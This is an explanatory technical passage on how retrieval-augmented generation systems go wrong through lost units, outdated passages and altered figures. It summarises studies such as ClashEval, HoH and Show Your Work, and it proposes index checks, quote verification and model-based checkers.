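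The length of the passages matters most when a heading is far from its figures. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) studied the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat. Some tables are in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million), and the heading that gives the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure. The researchers counted how many passages with figures lost their unit or year, first when they cut the text at a fixed length and then when they used a program that copies the headings into each passage.

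| Passage length in characters | No unit, fixed length | No unit, headings copied | No year, headings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 67.4% | 14.7% | 30.1% |
| 2,000 | 18.0% | 0.3% | 28.9% |
| 4,000 | 5.4% | 0.4% | 27.2% |

An engineer who shortens passages from 2,000 to 800 characters to make searches more precise would nearly quadruple the share of passages without a unit. Copying the headings into each passage almost solves that problem, but more than a quarter of the passages still have no year, because the accounts give the year only once for tables that run over many pages.

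The PDF converter also turned interest rates of 11.00 percent into 1100 by moving the decimal point into the cell below. Only 0.09 percent of the rows with numbers had a magnitude error like this, so a small random sample would probably miss them all.

Other documents lose less when they are parsed and cut. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested nine combinations of parser and cutting method on Indian regulations. The combinations preserved 98.3 to 99.8 percent of the evidence on average, and most of the differences in search quality seemed to come from ranking. This is a good reason not to assume that the parser caused every bad answer. But a test that checks whether the marked evidence is somewhere in the index can miss the loss of a unit given in a heading, unless the heading is marked as evidence too.

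### Outdated passages

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a company extends a deadline from 30 to 60 days, the old and new versions of its policy match a question about the deadline almost equally well. A search may therefore return both versions, or only the old one.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built 96,124 questions from facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. They gave Llama-3.1-70B one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages, and it answered 93 percent of the questions correctly and 4 percent wrongly. Adding one outdated passage lowered correct answers to 81 percent and raised wrong answers to 15 percent. The prompt included the current date, each passage's date, and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

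Ranking newer documents higher in the search cut the share of searches with an outdated document among the top five results from 88 to 50 percent, but it also cut the share with a current document from 87 to 70 percent. A document's age is weak evidence of whether it is still correct, so favouring new documents also lowers the rank of old ones that are still accurate.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied how outdated documents affect a model's answers to questions it answers correctly on its own. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as treatments that guidelines no longer recommend. In the medical part, one outdated document made a Llama model abandon 30 percent of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37 percent. An instruction to follow the document, which many companies give to stop models from inventing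 answers, raised these figures to 66 and 75 percent. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right.

The same researchers then kept the old document fixed and changed only the date of the question. The dates alone made little difference. When the prompt included the date the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47, though smaller models improved less. An index should therefore store both when a document was written and when it stops being valid.

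A program can also remove replaced facts before the search. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), ordinary retrieval gave the old value in 15 to 40 percent of cases when the model had to answer. A fixed rule that removed replaced values reduced this to between 0 and 3 percent. The program must first identify which document replaces which, and a search may not reveal this. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a note announcing that a security flaw had been fixed. The note ranked 420th among 2,300 documents for a question about the flaw because it used different words. The system read the original warning and answered that the flaw was still open.

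### Figures that contradict what the model knows

A language model may repeat an error from a retrieved document even when it can answer the question correctly without the document. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested this with 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. They altered the answer in the accompanying document, multiplying many of the numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10. When the document was wrong and the model had answered correctly without it, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8 percent of the time and Claude Opus did so 31.3 percent of the time.

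Models were less likely to accept large changes than small ones. In one example, the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, was 30 milligrams. GPT-4o answered 20 without the document and 30 with the correct document. It accepted an altered dose of 45 but rejected 3 and 300, returning to its original wrong answer of 20. If current models behave similarly, they are more likely to detect micrograms mistaken for milligrams, an error by a factor of 1,000, than kilograms mistaken for pounds.

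These models are more than two years old, but Ahmed and colleagues show that the problem persists with genuine documents. Newer methods that adjust how much a model relies on its documents have not solved it. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) compared several on the ClashEval questions with Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. AdaCAD, which strengthens the document's influence, scored 78.9 on correct documents and −67.0 on altered ones, 12 points worse than the plain model. GenRead, which ignores the document, scored about −9 on both. The best method therefore depends on how many documents are wrong, which the team doesn't know after a silent change.

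### Why free text has no schema for its meaning

A schema can require every passage to contain text, a date and the name of its source, but it cannot guarantee that the text still means what it did. A data contract can define a table column once, but the meaning of a sentence depends on context such as the heading above it, a footnote or a definition many pages earlier. "Reduce the dose" and "Do not reduce the dose" both fit any ordinary schema for text. To reject the wrong one, a schema would have to contain the right instruction, which would make retrieving the document unnecessary.

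A team can avoid part of this problem by moving the facts that would do the most harm if wrong out of the text. The hospital could keep drug doses in a table with separate fields for the amount, unit, patient group and period of validity. The agent would look up doses with a tool whose results the harness can check, and use the handbook only for explanations.

### Checks that carry over

Several checks for feature tables also work for documents, but each covers only some of the silent edits.

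| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version labels on the source, parser, cutting method and embedding model | Mismatched embeddings, a half-rebuilt index | A change that the supplier makes without a new version number |
| Freshness limits | A stopped refresh | A recent document that repeats an old rule |
| Fixed questions with known source passages | Lost passages, bad rankings | Faults in documents that no question covers |
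| Drift tests on retrieval scores | Mismatched embeddings, missing task descriptions | A changed figure in an otherwise identical passage |
| Extraction of figures with their units | Lost headings | A figure from the wrong column |

Version labels are the easiest protection against the embedding mismatch. The harness compares the model that embeds the question with the one recorded in the index, and stops the search if they differ. *When the Bill Falls* reports that vector databases, which store and search embeddings, treat the model as fixed, so the team has to add these labels itself.

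A freshness check should compare the source file with its indexed copy. Age alone is a bad reason to reject a document, since a law from 1998 may still apply. If the source file has changed since the program last indexed it, the indexed passages need replacing, however recent they are.

The team stores a fixed set of perhaps 100 questions, each with the passage that answers it, and repeats the searches after every change. If mismatched embeddings ranked 10,000 passages at random, each correct passage would have a 0.05 percent chance of being in the top five, so even ten questions would reveal the fault. Detecting smaller faults takes more questions. If a new parser damages 2 percent of passages, 100 questions on randomly chosen passages have an 87 percent chance of including at least one damaged passage.

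A retrieval test should check whether the right passage comes first and also count outdated statements further down the results. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared two ways of managing an agent's stored facts. Both returned the same top statement for every test question, but when the model was given no dates, the outdated statements lower in the results made accuracy differ by 29.5 percentage points with one language model and 65.6 with another.

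A drift test can use the similarity between each question and its best passage, pooled over a day. Mismatched embeddings may lower these scores sharply, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions usually have a similarity within 0.04 of zero. Real embeddings are not random, so the team should measure the drop by deliberately mixing two models in a test index. The change from 30 to 60 days would barely affect the scores.

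### Checking figures against their source

The most direct way to check a figure is to make the model quote the line it came from. Nandula (2026) tested this in *Show Your Work* with ten small open models and 1,000 questions about the financial reports of US companies. A program checked that the quote appeared on the page and contained the number. Depending on the model and set-up, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were wrong but passed this check.

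When the models answered without retries or extended reasoning, 57 percent of these errors had the wrong scale or unit, and 30 percent came from another period or column of the right line. One model correctly quoted a line from a Bank of America report but gave −2,874 instead of 3,145, the figure in the next column. Asking a model to try again after a failed check never reduced these errors, and it significantly increased them for four models. A retry can lead a model to find a line that contains its wrong number.

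Nandula suggests that models also quote the column heading and the statement of units, so a program can check how these relate to the figure. Ordinary code should then do any conversion. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), Mistral Small 4 got 301 of 1,000 unit conversions wrong, and 265 of these were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000.

### A language model as the checker

A second language model can check for problems that code can't, because it doesn't need a rule for each possible wording. For example, it can detect that "should" became "must" between two versions of a handbook, that a table has no unit, or that one passage withdraws another.

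A model's verdicts are less reliable than those of an exact check. Doulcet and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 an image of a page and two parsed versions of it. The model usually preferred a correct version to a faulty one, but when both had errors, it chose the one with the more severe error in 29 percent of comparisons. It also often preferred one version over another when they differed only in harmless formatting. The researchers collected one judgement per comparison with a single published prompt, so a better prompt or a stronger model might do better.

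Models may be especially likely to miss unit errors. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted errors into partly worked solutions and found that models often rechecked the work after an arithmetic error but frequently missed unit errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did correct one unit error, in which 180 minutes had become 10,800 seconds. Many of the questions did not specify a unit, so the comparison is rough.

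A checker also needs evidence beyond the retrieved passage, such as the original page, the previous version or a list of withdrawn documents. If the parser dropped "micrograms", the number 250 still looks complete, and if the search returned only the old policy, nothing contradicts it. Even recognising a problem may not be enough. Ahmed and colleagues found that models sometimes identified a document as outdated and followed it anyway, so the harness should withhold a rejected passage instead of adding a warning, as with tool results.

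Running this check when a document changes usually takes less work than running it when somebody asks a question. If the hospital revises 20 handbook pages a month and its agent answers 5,000 questions, a pharmacist can review the checker's list of changes for all 20 pages before they enter the index, but nobody could review all 5,000 answers.
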